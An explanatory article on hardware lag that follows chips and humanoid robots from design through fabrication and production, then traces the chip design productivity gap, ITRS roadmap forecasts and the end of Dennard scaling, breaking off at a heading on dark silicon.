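# The difficulty of designing and building hardware as fast as computing capability grows

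## How a chip or a robot goes from idea to finished product

Computing technology often permits far more than engineers have designed, checked and manufactured. This gap, whether measured as time or as a shortfall, is called hardware lag. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of responding engineers on custom-chip projects said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Tesla has installed most of a factory line for a million Optimus humanoid robots a year, but parts of the design are still changing and outside customers can expect deliveries only around the end of 2027, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

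Moore's law is the best-known measure of what chip technology permits. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on one chip had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade. Moore's law is an observation about an industry, not a law of physics, but chip companies came to plan by it. Each new process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology such as 3 nm, brought smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip. The pace has since slowed, but *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) still puts AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, at 320 billion transistors. Moore's law describes only how many transistors a factory can make, and engineers still have to arrange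 them into a design that works.

### The stages of a chip

Wong and colleagues divide that work into thirteen stages. The stages overlap, and engineers return to earlier ones whenever they discover a mistake later on. They do most of the work with electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing, checking and laying out chips.

Chip design begins with architecture. The architects start from product requirements: a market, a launch date and goals for performance, power and area (PPA), which designers trade against one another. They decide which blocks the chip will have, how much memory and silicon area each block gets and how wide the connections are, and they simulate many variants to see which changes increase speed the most. This work produces a specification, block diagrams and a rough floor plan. Companies also tell their suppliers at this stage, long before manufacturing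 begins, how many wafers and how much memory and packaging they expect to need.

Engineers then write the specification as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes which values move between the chip's registers (very small memories) on each clock cycle and what logic acts on them along the way. In most large chips, only 20–30% of this code is new. The rest consists of licensed blocks, such as memory controllers, that other firms have designed and tested.

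In verification, engineers gather evidence that the RTL matches the specification. They simulate the design on millions of random but legal inputs, and for smaller blocks they can also prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. Once the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL and allows only controlled corrections. The executive findings of Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which had 604 participants, report that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Wong and colleagues give a figure of up to 70%, but of effort rather than calendar time. While verification is under way, software teams load the design onto emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips that run it about a thousand times faster than simulation does, so that an operating system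 and drivers are nearly ready when the first silicon arrives.

Physical layout turns the frozen RTL code into geometry. It also requires a process design kit, which contains the rules and electrical models for manufacturing at a particular fab (a chip factory). Software translates the code into logic gates from a library of ready-made cells, places millions of these cells on the chip, wires them together through 10 to 19 layers of metal, and builds the network that delivers the clock signal. A change that speeds up one path can increase power use or crowd the wiring elsewhere, so engineers repeat these steps many times. The kit may be unfinished when they begin. Early customers of Intel's 18A process had version 0.3 of its kit in September 2022. Version 1.0 followed in July 2024, and Intel launched its own Panther Lake processors on the process in January 2026, more than three years after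 those customers had started.

At sign-off, the layout goes through a last set of checks. The tools compare it with thousands of geometric rules from the fab, confirm that the drawn wires match the intended circuit, and calculate whether every signal arrives on time and every transistor gets enough voltage. The company then sends the finished file to the fab, a step called tape-out, after the magnetic tape once used. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that going from first RTL to tape-out usually takes 18 months to two years, but took nine months for OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip.

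A mask shop turns the file into photomasks, the master templates for printing each layer onto silicon. Software first adds tiny correcting shapes to the pattern, because light distorts features this small, and electron beams then write it. *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (Semiconductor Engineering), written when 7 nm was the next node, reported that writing one mask took 30 hours on a conventional machine and 10 hours on a new one with 262,144 beams. The whole job, including data preparation and inspection, takes longer. Mask makers reported an average of 11 days for masks between 7 and 11 nm in Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*. An advanced set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars, which is one reason companies dread a respin, in which the fab must manufacture a corrected version of a faulty chip.

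Wafer fabrication takes in the masks and blank discs of silicon and puts out wafers covered with dies, the individual chips before cutting. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, and waiting between steps adds more time than anything else. The arithmetic is simple:

cycle time = work in progress ÷ rate at which work starts

A fab that holds 12,000 lots of wafers and finishes 4,000 lots a month takes three months to process each lot. A lot usually contains 25 wafers, and none moves on until all have been through the machine. Lots also wait longer in queues as the fab runs closer to full capacity. Finer nodes have needed more layers. At about a day per layer, Semiconductor Engineering estimated 40 days at 28 nm, 60 at 14 and 10 nm, and 80 to 85 at 7 nm. Those estimates assumed lithography without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. A director at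 ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, expected them to save at least a month at 7 nm.

Wong and colleagues say that current chips spend three to four months in the fab, but elsewhere they give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the shorter one also includes the time to make the masks. Two to four months is a fair working range, and a customer who pays for priority can shorten the wait by several weeks.

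Packaging joins the dies to a base with electrical contacts and protects them. AI processors need advanced packaging, which places processor dies close to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that an AI chip's logic dies pass through the fab about 16 weeks before the chip ships and are packaged about 8 weeks before. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, allows 4 to 8 weeks for final assembly and test, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for packaging.

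When the first samples arrive, engineers power them up, run the firmware that the software team prepared on emulators, and probe individual signals when something goes wrong. They also run chips hot for 72 to 168 hours to bring out early failures. Some faults need only a firmware workaround, others need a small change to the metal layers, and the worst need a new design cycle and a full set of masks. Testing can go quickly when there are few problems. The chip company Rebellions had its Rebel-Quad processor fully running five weeks after first silicon, according to *Using Synopsys Tools, Complex AI SoC Achieves Verification in 5 Weeks* (Benson, 2025).

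Volume production begins once a version passes. The fab raises the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Testers sort the chips by speed, and partly defective ones are sold as cheaper models with some sections switched off. There is little evidence on how long this ramp takes. In a SemiWiki interview, a supplier to chip designers estimated two to three years from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to production, but the supplier sells faster design methods and so has a reason to stress how slow present ones are. Individual cases do not contradict the estimate. For example, the start-up Bolt Graphics switched on a small test chip in October 2026, but volume production of its Zeus graphics processor, a separate design, is not due until 2028, according to Engadget's *Bolt Graphics powers on its first Zeus GPU*.

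The last stage is installation, which turns chips, boards, drivers, cooling and electricity into usable computing capacity. How long it takes depends heavily on the site. Jalapeño chips first ran in May 2026, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* puts the start of large-scale deployment at the end of that year.

| Stage | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture through to first samples | 2–3 years | SemiWiki |
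| RTL, verification, layout and sign-off, up to tape-out | 18 months to 2 years | Tom's Hardware |
| Verification alone | About half of project time | Siemens |
| One mask (7–11 nm, 2019) | 11 days on average | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Wafer fabrication, per mask layer | 1–1.5 days | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Wafer fabrication, whole process | 3–4 months | Wong and colleagues |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
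| Testing of first samples | 5 weeks in a fast case; a respin adds months | Benson; Wong and colleagues |
| First samples to volume production | 12–18 months | SemiWiki |
| First working samples to start of installation | About 7 months (one chip, planned) | Tom's Hardware; Futurum Group |

The longer time spans roughly agree. Design takes 18 months to two years and fabrication takes two to four months, for a total of 20 to 28 months. That leaves four to eight months of the supplier's two to three years for architecture and packaging. The route from concept to volume production then takes three to four and a half years. If the number of transistors a fab can offer doubles every two years, it grows about three- to fivefold in that time, so architects who want to use the newest process have to design for one that is still being developed.

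### The stages of a robot

A robot contains chips, but its body is developed differently. Mechanical designers start from the robot's tasks, loads and target price, then draw the frame and joints. They have to make trade-offs, because a bigger battery adds weight, which drains the battery, and a robot strong enough for heavy labour can injure the people next to it. Each joint needs an actuator, the motor and gearing that move it, which the designers choose or develop to fit the force and speed required. Sensors supply the control software with data on vision, force and touch. Touch is the weak point. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, explained in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that a person can find a single grain of sand by feel and no robot hand comes close.

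Engineers assemble the parts into a prototype to show that the robot can do a task once. Durability testing then has to show that it can repeat the task hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, that test would run day and night for more than seven months.

A prototype that passes its tests may still be impossible to produce cheaply. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, redesigned nearly every component between its second and third models so that it could replace computer-controlled cutting (CNC machining) with die-casting, moulding and stamping. The company told The Robot Report that parts which once took over a week to machine now take less than 20 seconds to make with steel moulds. But the moulds are expensive, and changing a part's shape later can mean paying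 for new ones.

Suppliers also have to expand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes a circular problem in which suppliers don't invest in high-volume production of humanoid parts because orders are too small to justify it. Figure set up a new supply chain, and says it then went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The final increase in production can therefore be fast, but only after the redesign, tooling and suppliers are in place.

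### Design lag, production lag and use lag

Delays along these routes have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Design lag arises when engineers cannot specify or check a product in time. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a joint planning document of the chip industry, already showed this lag. It reported that manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years, with high uncertainty. Its main warning was that the cost of design threatened the industry's further progress more than anything else did. The roadmap also described the design productivity gap, in which the number of available transistors grows faster than engineers' ability to design with them.

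Production lag occurs when a design is finished but nobody can make it in quantity. A single step can cause the lag while others have spare capacity. In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, so packaging and memory limited output more than logic die production did.

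Use lag occurs when hardware exists but its owners cannot use all its capacity. For example, a data centre without enough electricity cannot run all the processors its owner could buy. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript*, Ho equated OpenAI's limit on computing with the power it can get into data centres.

People who know the humanoid robot industry well disagree about whether supply or demand is holding it back. J.P. Morgan's analysts called the robots supply-constrained and listed hands, actuators, the robot's "brain" and production capacity as the bottlenecks, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026). Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, had earlier argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that building the machines is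 the easiest part and that demand is the bigger problem. More factories would put more robots to work if J.P. Morgan is right, but most of the extra robots would go unsold if Wise is.

Hardware can also be ready before the software. According to the Hindustan Times article, the fastest and strongest robot bodies already exceed human abilities, yet more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Software is part of the reason. A humanoid that has rehearsed its routine in simulation can still fall over an unexpected kerb, and a stronger motor would not prevent that. Many of these bodies would also wear out too soon in a dusty factory.

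## Chips grew faster than engineers' ability to design them

In the mid-1990s, planners in the chip industry began to worry that fabs would soon offer more transistors than anyone could design with. Spencer and Seitz (1997) reported in *Engines of Progress*, written for a US National Research Council volume, that chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year while designers' productivity grew by about 20%. Experts from industry, government and universities had agreed on these rates. William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, expected design costs, team sizes and design times to become major barriers by the end of the century. He was not sure that engineers could design a logic chip with 100 million transistors, when the largest chips of the day had about 20 million.

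### How large the gap was

The design productivity gap compares two growth rates, so small differences between them add up quickly:

gap after n years = ((1 + growth in transistors) ÷ (1 + growth in design productivity))ⁿ

At Spencer's rates, the number of transistors on a chip grows 110-fold in ten years, while an engineer's output grows 6.2-fold. A company that needed 10 engineers to design a chip at the start of the decade would need about 18 times as many, or 180, at the end.

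Harry Foster, a verification specialist at the design-tool company Mentor Graphics (now part of Siemens), gave lower figures for the same warning. In *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013), he reported that SEMATECH had compared growth of 40% a year in manufacturing capability with 20% in design. At those rates, the gap is just under 5-fold and the company needs 47 engineers. In the slides for another talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, Foster assumed that transistor counts double every 18 months and the logic that engineers can design doubles every two years, which gives a gap of about 3-fold.

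| Basis | Transistors, growth per year | Design, growth per year | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Seitz, chip complexity | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| Foster (2013), manufacturing capability | 40% | 20% | 5-fold |
| Foster's slides, an assumption | 59% | 41% | 3-fold |
| Spencer's forecast for a PC chip | 31% | 20% | 2.4-fold |

The last row uses a forecast from a different part of Spencer's text, that a chip for personal computers would go from 10 million transistors in 1995 to nearly 50 million six years later. The 60% rate fits memory chips much better, which Spencer's roadmap projected would grow from 64 million bits in 1995 to 64 billion in 2010, or 58% a year. But memory needs little design work, because engineers draw one storage cell and repeat it. The 18-fold gap therefore probably overstates the problem logic designers faced.

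### What the industry's roadmap asked of designers

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) *Design* (2001) set targets for the number of logic transistors each member of a ten-person team would have to design per year: 1.2 million in 2001, 2.6 million in 2004, 5.9 million in 2007, 13.5 million in 2010, 37.4 million in 2013 and 117.3 million in 2016. That is a 98-fold increase in 15 years, or about 36% a year.

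These targets describe one imaginary product, the main chip of a handheld organiser. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) lists its contents. In 2001 it had 12 million logic transistors, of which half a million made up four small processor cores. The planners assumed that processor logic would quadruple with each process node and other logic would double. Five nodes later, in 2016, the chip would have 512 million transistors of processor logic and 368 million of other logic, 880 million in all. The planners also wanted the design time to fall from twelve months to nine. Ten engineers would then each have to design 880 ÷ 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 117 million, transistors a year.

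So more than half of the 2016 target consisted of processor cores. If all of that growth came from adding cores, the chip would hold 4,096 copies of a core that engineers had to design only once, making the target far less demanding than it looked. Two years later, the ITRS's *Design* (2003) postponed nearly the same level, 113 million, to 2018.

The ITRS also modelled what the handheld chip would cost to design:

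design cost = yearly cost of one engineer with tools × gates on the chip ÷ gates one engineer designs per year

A gate is a small logic circuit, which the ITRS counted as four transistors. Gartner/Dataquest, a market research firm, estimated that an engineer designed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. The handheld chip of 2001 had 3 million gates, so designing it took about 33 engineer-years. By then, an engineer with tools cost about $460,000 a year at the ITRS's rates, so the design cost roughly $15 million. At 1990 productivity, the same chip would have taken 750 engineer-years and cost over $340 million. The planners repeated the calculation for larger chips in 2003 and again in the ITRS's *Design* (2009).

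| Edition | Logic gates on the chip | Hardware design cost | Cost without the improvements since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 million | $15.1 million | $342 million |
| 2003 | 4.9 million | $20.1 million | $630 million |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | $15.7 million | about $1,800 million |

Without better methods, companies would have designed simpler chips rather than pay the costs in the right-hand column, as the ITRS acknowledged. The gap between the two cost columns mostly reflects the productivity estimate, which is shaky. A Japanese roadmap group put 1999 productivity at 360,000 gates a year for new logic, more than six times Gartner/Dataquest's figure. The 2003 and 2009 editions both give average growth since 1990 as 39.6% a year, but their tables work out at about 30% and 35%. The low cost for 2009 also depends on a doubling of productivity that the planners credited to that same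 year.

### Foster's case that the gap never took effect

Sixteen years after SEMATECH's warning, the predicted barrier had not stopped chips from growing. Foster concluded that "the industry never felt the effects" of the gap, and used a 2012 survey of chip projects by the Wilson Research Group to explain why. In Siemens' *Part 4*, Foster reported from an earlier survey in the series that the peak number of designers on a project had hardly risen between 2007 and 2010, although designs had become larger. Foster attributed this partly to the reuse of existing blocks and further automation.

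Foster did not think the industry was safe. In the 2013 talk, Foster, whose employer sold verification tools, also warned of a worse gap in verification.

An example with invented numbers shows how each remedy works. Suppose a chip has room for 100 million transistors, and one engineer can design 1 million transistors of new logic a year. Designing the whole chip from scratch would take 100 engineer-years.

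Reuse means taking finished blocks from an earlier chip or licensing them from another firm. Engineers still have to choose each block, connect it to the rest of the design and check that the two work together. The ITRS assumed that they handle reused logic twice as fast as new logic. If 60 of the 100 million transistors are in reused blocks, those take 30 engineer-years and the other 40 million take 40, for a total of 70. The ITRS also estimated that a reusable block takes two to five times as much effort to design as one for a single chip, because its designers can't know exactly which chips will use it. A block that would normally take 10 engineer-years then takes 20 to 50. Each later chip that uses it saves 5, so it takes two to eight more chips to recover the extra effort. Reuse therefore suits standard parts such as memory controllers, which almost every chip needs. According to Foster's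 *Trends in Functional Verification*, an advanced chip could contain about 150 reused blocks by 2016.

Copying a core saves even more design work. Suppose engineers spend 5 engineer-years designing one processor core of 5 million transistors and place it on the chip 16 times. The copies fill 80 million of the chip's 100 million transistors. The other 20 million are new logic, so the total is 25 engineer-years, plus the work of connecting the cores and keeping their shared data consistent. In 2001, the ITRS expected the number of cores on a processor to double with every node while each core stayed at 20 to 25 million transistors. In Foster's 2016 survey, 49% of designs had at least two embedded processors and 16% had eight or more. Four years later, the *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) found nearly the same shares, 48% and 17%. By 2026, nearly all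 designs in the survey had at least one embedded processor, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

Memory is the easiest way to fill a chip. A program called a memory compiler repeats one hand-designed storage cell in rows and columns to the size the engineer asks for, then adds the circuits that select a row. The ITRS treated the design effort for memory as negligible. If 80 million of the transistors are memory, the chip takes only 20 engineer-years to design, but it has only 20 million transistors of logic.

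Automatic synthesis speeds up the design of new logic. For example, an engineer may write RTL code that stores the sum of two 32-bit numbers in a register. The synthesis tool builds an adder from ready-made library cells, then swaps in faster or smaller cells until the circuit meets its timing target. A common textbook adder uses 28 transistors per bit, or about 900 for 32 bits. To add 64-bit numbers instead, the engineer changes one number in the code, and the tool builds an adder with twice as many transistors. If such tools double an engineer's output to 2 million transistors a year, a 100-million-transistor chip takes 50 engineer-years to design, even if every part of it is new.

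A company can also hire more engineers. With 100 engineers instead of 10, the chip ideally takes one year instead of ten. The work still adds up to 100 engineer-years, and in practice more, because a larger team spends more time on coordination.

| Approach | New logic, million transistors | Engineer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from scratch | 100 | 100 |
| 60 million transistors in reused blocks | 40 | 70 |
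| One core placed 16 times | 25 | 25 |
| 80 million transistors of memory | 20 | 20 |
| Tools that double output | 100 | 50 |
| Ten times as many engineers | 100 | 100 or more |

### Which remedies raised productivity

Only better tools let an engineer in this example design more new logic per year. Reuse, copying and memory save effort because less of the chip is new. How much each contributed in practice can be worked out roughly from the ITRS's 2009 table, which credits each improvement since 1990 with a percentage gain:

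- Reuse and copying: 4.4 × 1.39 × 3 × 2 ≈ 37-fold. The factors stand for the reuse of small blocks (1997), large blocks (1999) and very large blocks (2007), and for many identical cores (2009).
- Tools and working methods: 1.39 × 1.64 × 1.64 × 1.375 × 1.6 ≈ 8-fold. These include automatic placement and wiring, engineers who could take a block all the way from RTL to layout, and integrated suites for layout and verification.

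Together they account for the 300-fold increase in the table, from 4,000 gates a year to 1.2 million. But an 8-fold gain over 19 years is about 12% a year, well below the 20% that SEMATECH had considered alarming.

Even 12% may be too high. The last factor, 1.6, assumes that in 2005 engineers would begin to describe whole systems at a level above RTL and let software work out the details. Semiconductor Engineering's *Does System Design Still Need Abstraction?* found that this change had still not happened around 2018. Without it, tools and methods account for a 5-fold gain, or 9% a year. This matters for forecasts too, because the ITRS kept its projected costs down by assuming that each future improvement would arrive. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) states that costs stay manageable as long as the expected tools come on time.

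If these figures are roughly right, engineers' ability to design new logic did fall behind, at least as fast as SEMATECH had feared. Companies coped by designing less of each chip from scratch. Foster is right that the gap didn't stop the industry, but the title of the talk goes too far.

Foster (2017) later gave a far larger estimate in the slides *Trends in Functional Verification*, which put the growth in design productivity since 1985 at five orders of magnitude. The chart showing this growth compares the world's output of transistors with its number of electronic engineers. That ratio rises whenever a fab makes more copies of an old chip, so it is a poor measure of design productivity.

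Avoiding new design can benefit the industry as a whole, just as better tools do. If 50 companies license the same memory controller, 49 teams can do something else, and the customers get a controller that works. But copying cores makes more work for programmers, who have to divide tasks among the cores, and not every task divides well. In the ITRS's 2009 model, software for the handheld chip cost $29.6 million to develop, nearly twice as much as the hardware.

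In *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Andrew Kahng, a design researcher at UC San Diego, rejected the obvious remedy of filling spare transistors with memory and reused logic because it "does not create high-value designs". In 2001 the ITRS calculated that memory would have to fill about 95% of a chip by 2016 if chip size stayed constant, the design budget stayed at 10 engineer-years, and productivity grew by 42% per node. At one node every three years, that growth is about 12% a year, close to what tools and methods later achieved on their own.

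The outcome was much milder. In Foster's 2016 survey, almost 20% of projects involved designs with over 500 million gates, excluding memory. At four transistors per gate, that is 2 billion logic transistors, more than twice what the ITRS had planned for its handheld chip. These projects probably had far more than 10 engineer-years available, but they show that logic kept growing and memory did not crowd it out.

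The industry still felt the limits of its design tools, especially in layout. *21st Century Digital Design Tools*, a 2013 paper from the chip designer Nvidia, argued that the available software dated from when designs had millions of gates and could not handle billions. According to the paper, teams spent months and a great deal of labour getting from the final RTL to tape-out, and even moving an existing design to a new process node was slow.

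The AMD processor has 320 billion transistors. Even if half were memory, the rest would make up 40 billion gates, which would take more than 33,000 engineer-years to design at the ITRS's 2009 rate of 1.2 million gates per engineer per year. Companies can build chips this large because repeated copies of a few designs fill most of the area.

### What happened to teams and costs

Teams did grow, though far more slowly than chips. Foster's surveys recorded the average peak number of engineers per project:

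| Year | Design engineers | Verification engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 2010 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 |

The whole team grew by 75% in nine years, while a doubling every two years would have multiplied the transistors on a leading chip by 23. The ratio of these numbers does not measure productivity, because the survey covers chips of every size. In 2016, the number of surveyed projects with fewer than 100,000 gates, possibly simple sensors, rose sharply, and these pull the average down.

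By 2022 the average project had about 12 designers and 12 verification engineers at its peak, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, and 66% of projects were late. In Siemens' *Part 8*, Foster calculated that demand had grown since 2007 by 2.7% a year for designers and 6.2% a year for verification engineers. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so about three-quarters of the engineering effort on an average project went into verification. The imbalance is greatest for processors. In 2001 the ITRS counted two verification engineers for each designer on microprocessor teams, and by 2022 a ratio of five to one was not unusual.

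Most of the new engineers were not designing, so larger teams did less to close the original gap than their size suggests. Copying and reuse help less with verification than with design, because a block that worked in one chip can still fail in the next when it shares memory or a clock signal with blocks its designers never saw.

Design costs are much less certain than team sizes. The most often quoted figures for recent process nodes come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy. Around 2018, IBS estimated that designing an advanced chip cost about $50 million at 28 nm, $300 million at 7 nm and $540 million at 5 nm. These estimates include licensed blocks, software, prototypes and testing, though readers often take them for the cost of drawing the circuits alone. Chip Design (2015) described a chart that similarly included software, prototyping, validation, verification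 and the qualification of licensed blocks in the cost of each node.

Estimates of design cost depend heavily on which items they include. In the ITRS's 2009 model, adding software raises the cost of the same chip from $15.7 million to $45.3 million. A single figure per node also doesn't account for how much of a chip is new. A company that reuses most of its blocks from the previous generation can pay far less than the estimate, while one starting with a new architecture may pay more. Companies also build larger chips on newer nodes, so part of the increase reflects what customers chose to build, not the difficulty of the node. IBS sells the reports behind its estimates, so outsiders can't easily check the assumptions. The IBS numbers are reasonable as a rough budget for an ambitious new chip and its software, but they are not good evidence of how productive designers are.

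In the ITRS's 2009 model, an engineer and their tools together cost roughly $600,000 a year. At that price, $540 million would pay for about 900 engineer-years, including the programmers' time.

ITRS planners wanted a new design to take nine months by 2016, but in 2026 teams still usually need 18 months to two years to reach tape-out. OpenAI's Jalapeño is an exception. Larger designs may not be the only reason the work still takes this long. Writing for Siemens in September 2026, Foster argued that the complexity of chips has changed in kind, because more of the faults now involve firmware, security, power and how hardware and software interact.

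## Why a chip cannot use all the transistors it could hold

Even a chip without faults can leave many of its transistors idle. Heat limits how many can switch at once, wires take up space and slow signals down, and memory often delivers data too slowly to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Processor designers have had to work around this problem since the mid-2000s.

### When smaller transistors were faster for free

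A logic gate uses energy when its output changes, because it has to charge or discharge the wires and gates that follow it. For a gate that switches on every clock cycle, the power is roughly

P = C·V²·f

C is the gate's capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Halving the voltage cuts the power by three-quarters.

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and five colleagues showed the effects of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, now known as Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calculates these effects for the usual factor of 1.4 per generation. The first column of figures below follows that calculation, and the other two show the effects of keeping the voltage constant.

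| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates on the chip | × 1.96 | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.71 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.51 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 1.96 | × 1.4 |

Suppose a 100-watt chip has 100 million gates and runs at 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second) and 1.4 volts. One generation later, a chip of the same size has 196 million gates and runs at 1.4 GHz and 1 volt, but still uses 100 watts. It can do up to 2.7 times as much work per second without extra cooling.

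### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, gives an example in which leakage changes 100-fold when the threshold changes by about 0.16 volts, or tenfold for every 0.08 volts. This relationship depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

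Supply voltages fell from 5 volts on 500 nm processes to about 1.3 volts at 130 nm. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2005 that voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, on later processes. If the earlier trend had continued, chips at 32 nm would have run at about 0.3 volts.

Designers had also divided each instruction into shorter steps so that clock speeds could double every generation, faster than the transistors improved. This raised power per unit of area 30-fold and used up their safety margin. Horowitz (2014) dates the end of rapid clock growth to the early 2000s, when processors reached the limit of air cooling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock speeds levelled off.

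If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, the share of a chip's gates that can switch within the old power limit falls to 71% after one generation and 19% after five. Real voltages did fall a little, so this calculation overstates the problem.

### A clock forecast that failed

The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap, the ITRS, forecast that the clock speeds of leading processors would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

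Actual chips barely sped up. Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 ran at 3.33 GHz and could boost to 3.6 GHz, according to TechSpot's *Intel Core i7-980X Extreme Edition*. Three years later, TechSpot's *Intel Core i7-4770K* listed a top speed of 3.9 GHz, and Intel gives 4.0 GHz for a desktop chip it launched in 2016. Mainframe processors were faster, at 5.2 GHz in 2010 and 5.5 GHz in 2012, according to IBM's *GS05 zEC12 News* (2012).

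| Year | 2001 forecast | Intel desktop chip, top speed | Forecast ÷ Intel chip | Voltage assumed in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 3.2 | 0.6 V |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 5.0 | 0.5 V |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 7.2 | 0.4 V |

The planners expected the supply voltage to drop from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, with a threshold of 0.003 volts and a thousand times as much leakage per unit of transistor width, but desktop processors of the 2010s still needed around 1 volt. At 1 volt, each switch takes 2.8 times as much energy as at 0.6 volts, 4 times as much as at 0.5 and 6.3 times as much as at 0.4. These ratios are close to the shortfalls in the table. The match is partly luck, because the real chips also differed from the projected ones in size and number of gates, but it shows that voltage alone could account for most of the error.

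The planners knew about the problem. Kahng told the audience that clock speeds could no longer double with every node and that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. An ITRS figure could be a requirement as much as a prediction, and some requirements had no known solution. Readers could easily miss this in charts such as *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, from the website for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which used ITRS projections as its data for 2001 to 2016.

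Forecasts in later editions of the ITRS were more cautious but still too high. The 2011 edition projected that high-performance processors would reach 7.34 GHz in 2013. The 2013 edition reduced this to 5.5 GHz, according to Chan, Kahng and colleagues in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*.

Transistor counts kept growing in the meantime. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compared a 2004 Pentium 4, which had 125 million transistors, with a later Intel processor that had 1.4 billion, about 11 times as many. The newer chip's top clock speed of 4.4 GHz was only slightly higher, but it had four cores and built-in graphics, and it was rated at 88 watts instead of 115.

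### Why chips held fewer transistors than factories could print

The ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) reported that the number of transistors per square millimetre in actual chips had grown only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007, although lithography, the technology used to print them, still allowed it to double. The ITRS called this shortfall the design capability gap, which is separate from the gap in engineers' productivity. The gap widens by 25% per generation, so after three generations a chip has about half the transistors it could have had, and after five about a third.

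Chan and colleagues used a chip-analysis firm's measurements of products from 65 nm to 20 nm to find out why chips held fewer transistors than their feature sizes allowed. Relative to the smallest printable features, a memory cell took up as much area as before and a simple logic gate slightly less, so the extra space was going to whatever surrounds and protects these cells. Designers leave empty areas so that the wires fit, add power lines, choose larger cells where a signal has to travel fast, and allow extra margin in case some transistors turn out slow or wear out.

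Thinner wires also slow signals. If a copper wire becomes half as wide and half as thick, its resistance per millimetre at least quadruples. Partly for this reason, manufacturers stopped shrinking the lowest wiring layers on schedule. In 2011 the ITRS forecast that half the distance between neighbouring wires would be 27 nm in 2013, but the next edition put it at 40 nm. A circuit laid out at the wider spacing needs 2.2 times the area, so the wiring was more than a full generation behind the forecast.

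In 2013 the planners also cut the expected growth in the number of cores from 60% per node to 26%, because of limits on power and on how well programs could use more cores. They hoped that better design methods would recover one generation of density by 2019. Such methods include error-correcting codes, which let engineers use less reliable memory cells, and circuits that adjust their own voltage so that they need less margin. These methods take design effort, whereas a finer process used to increase density automatically.

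### The dark silicon study

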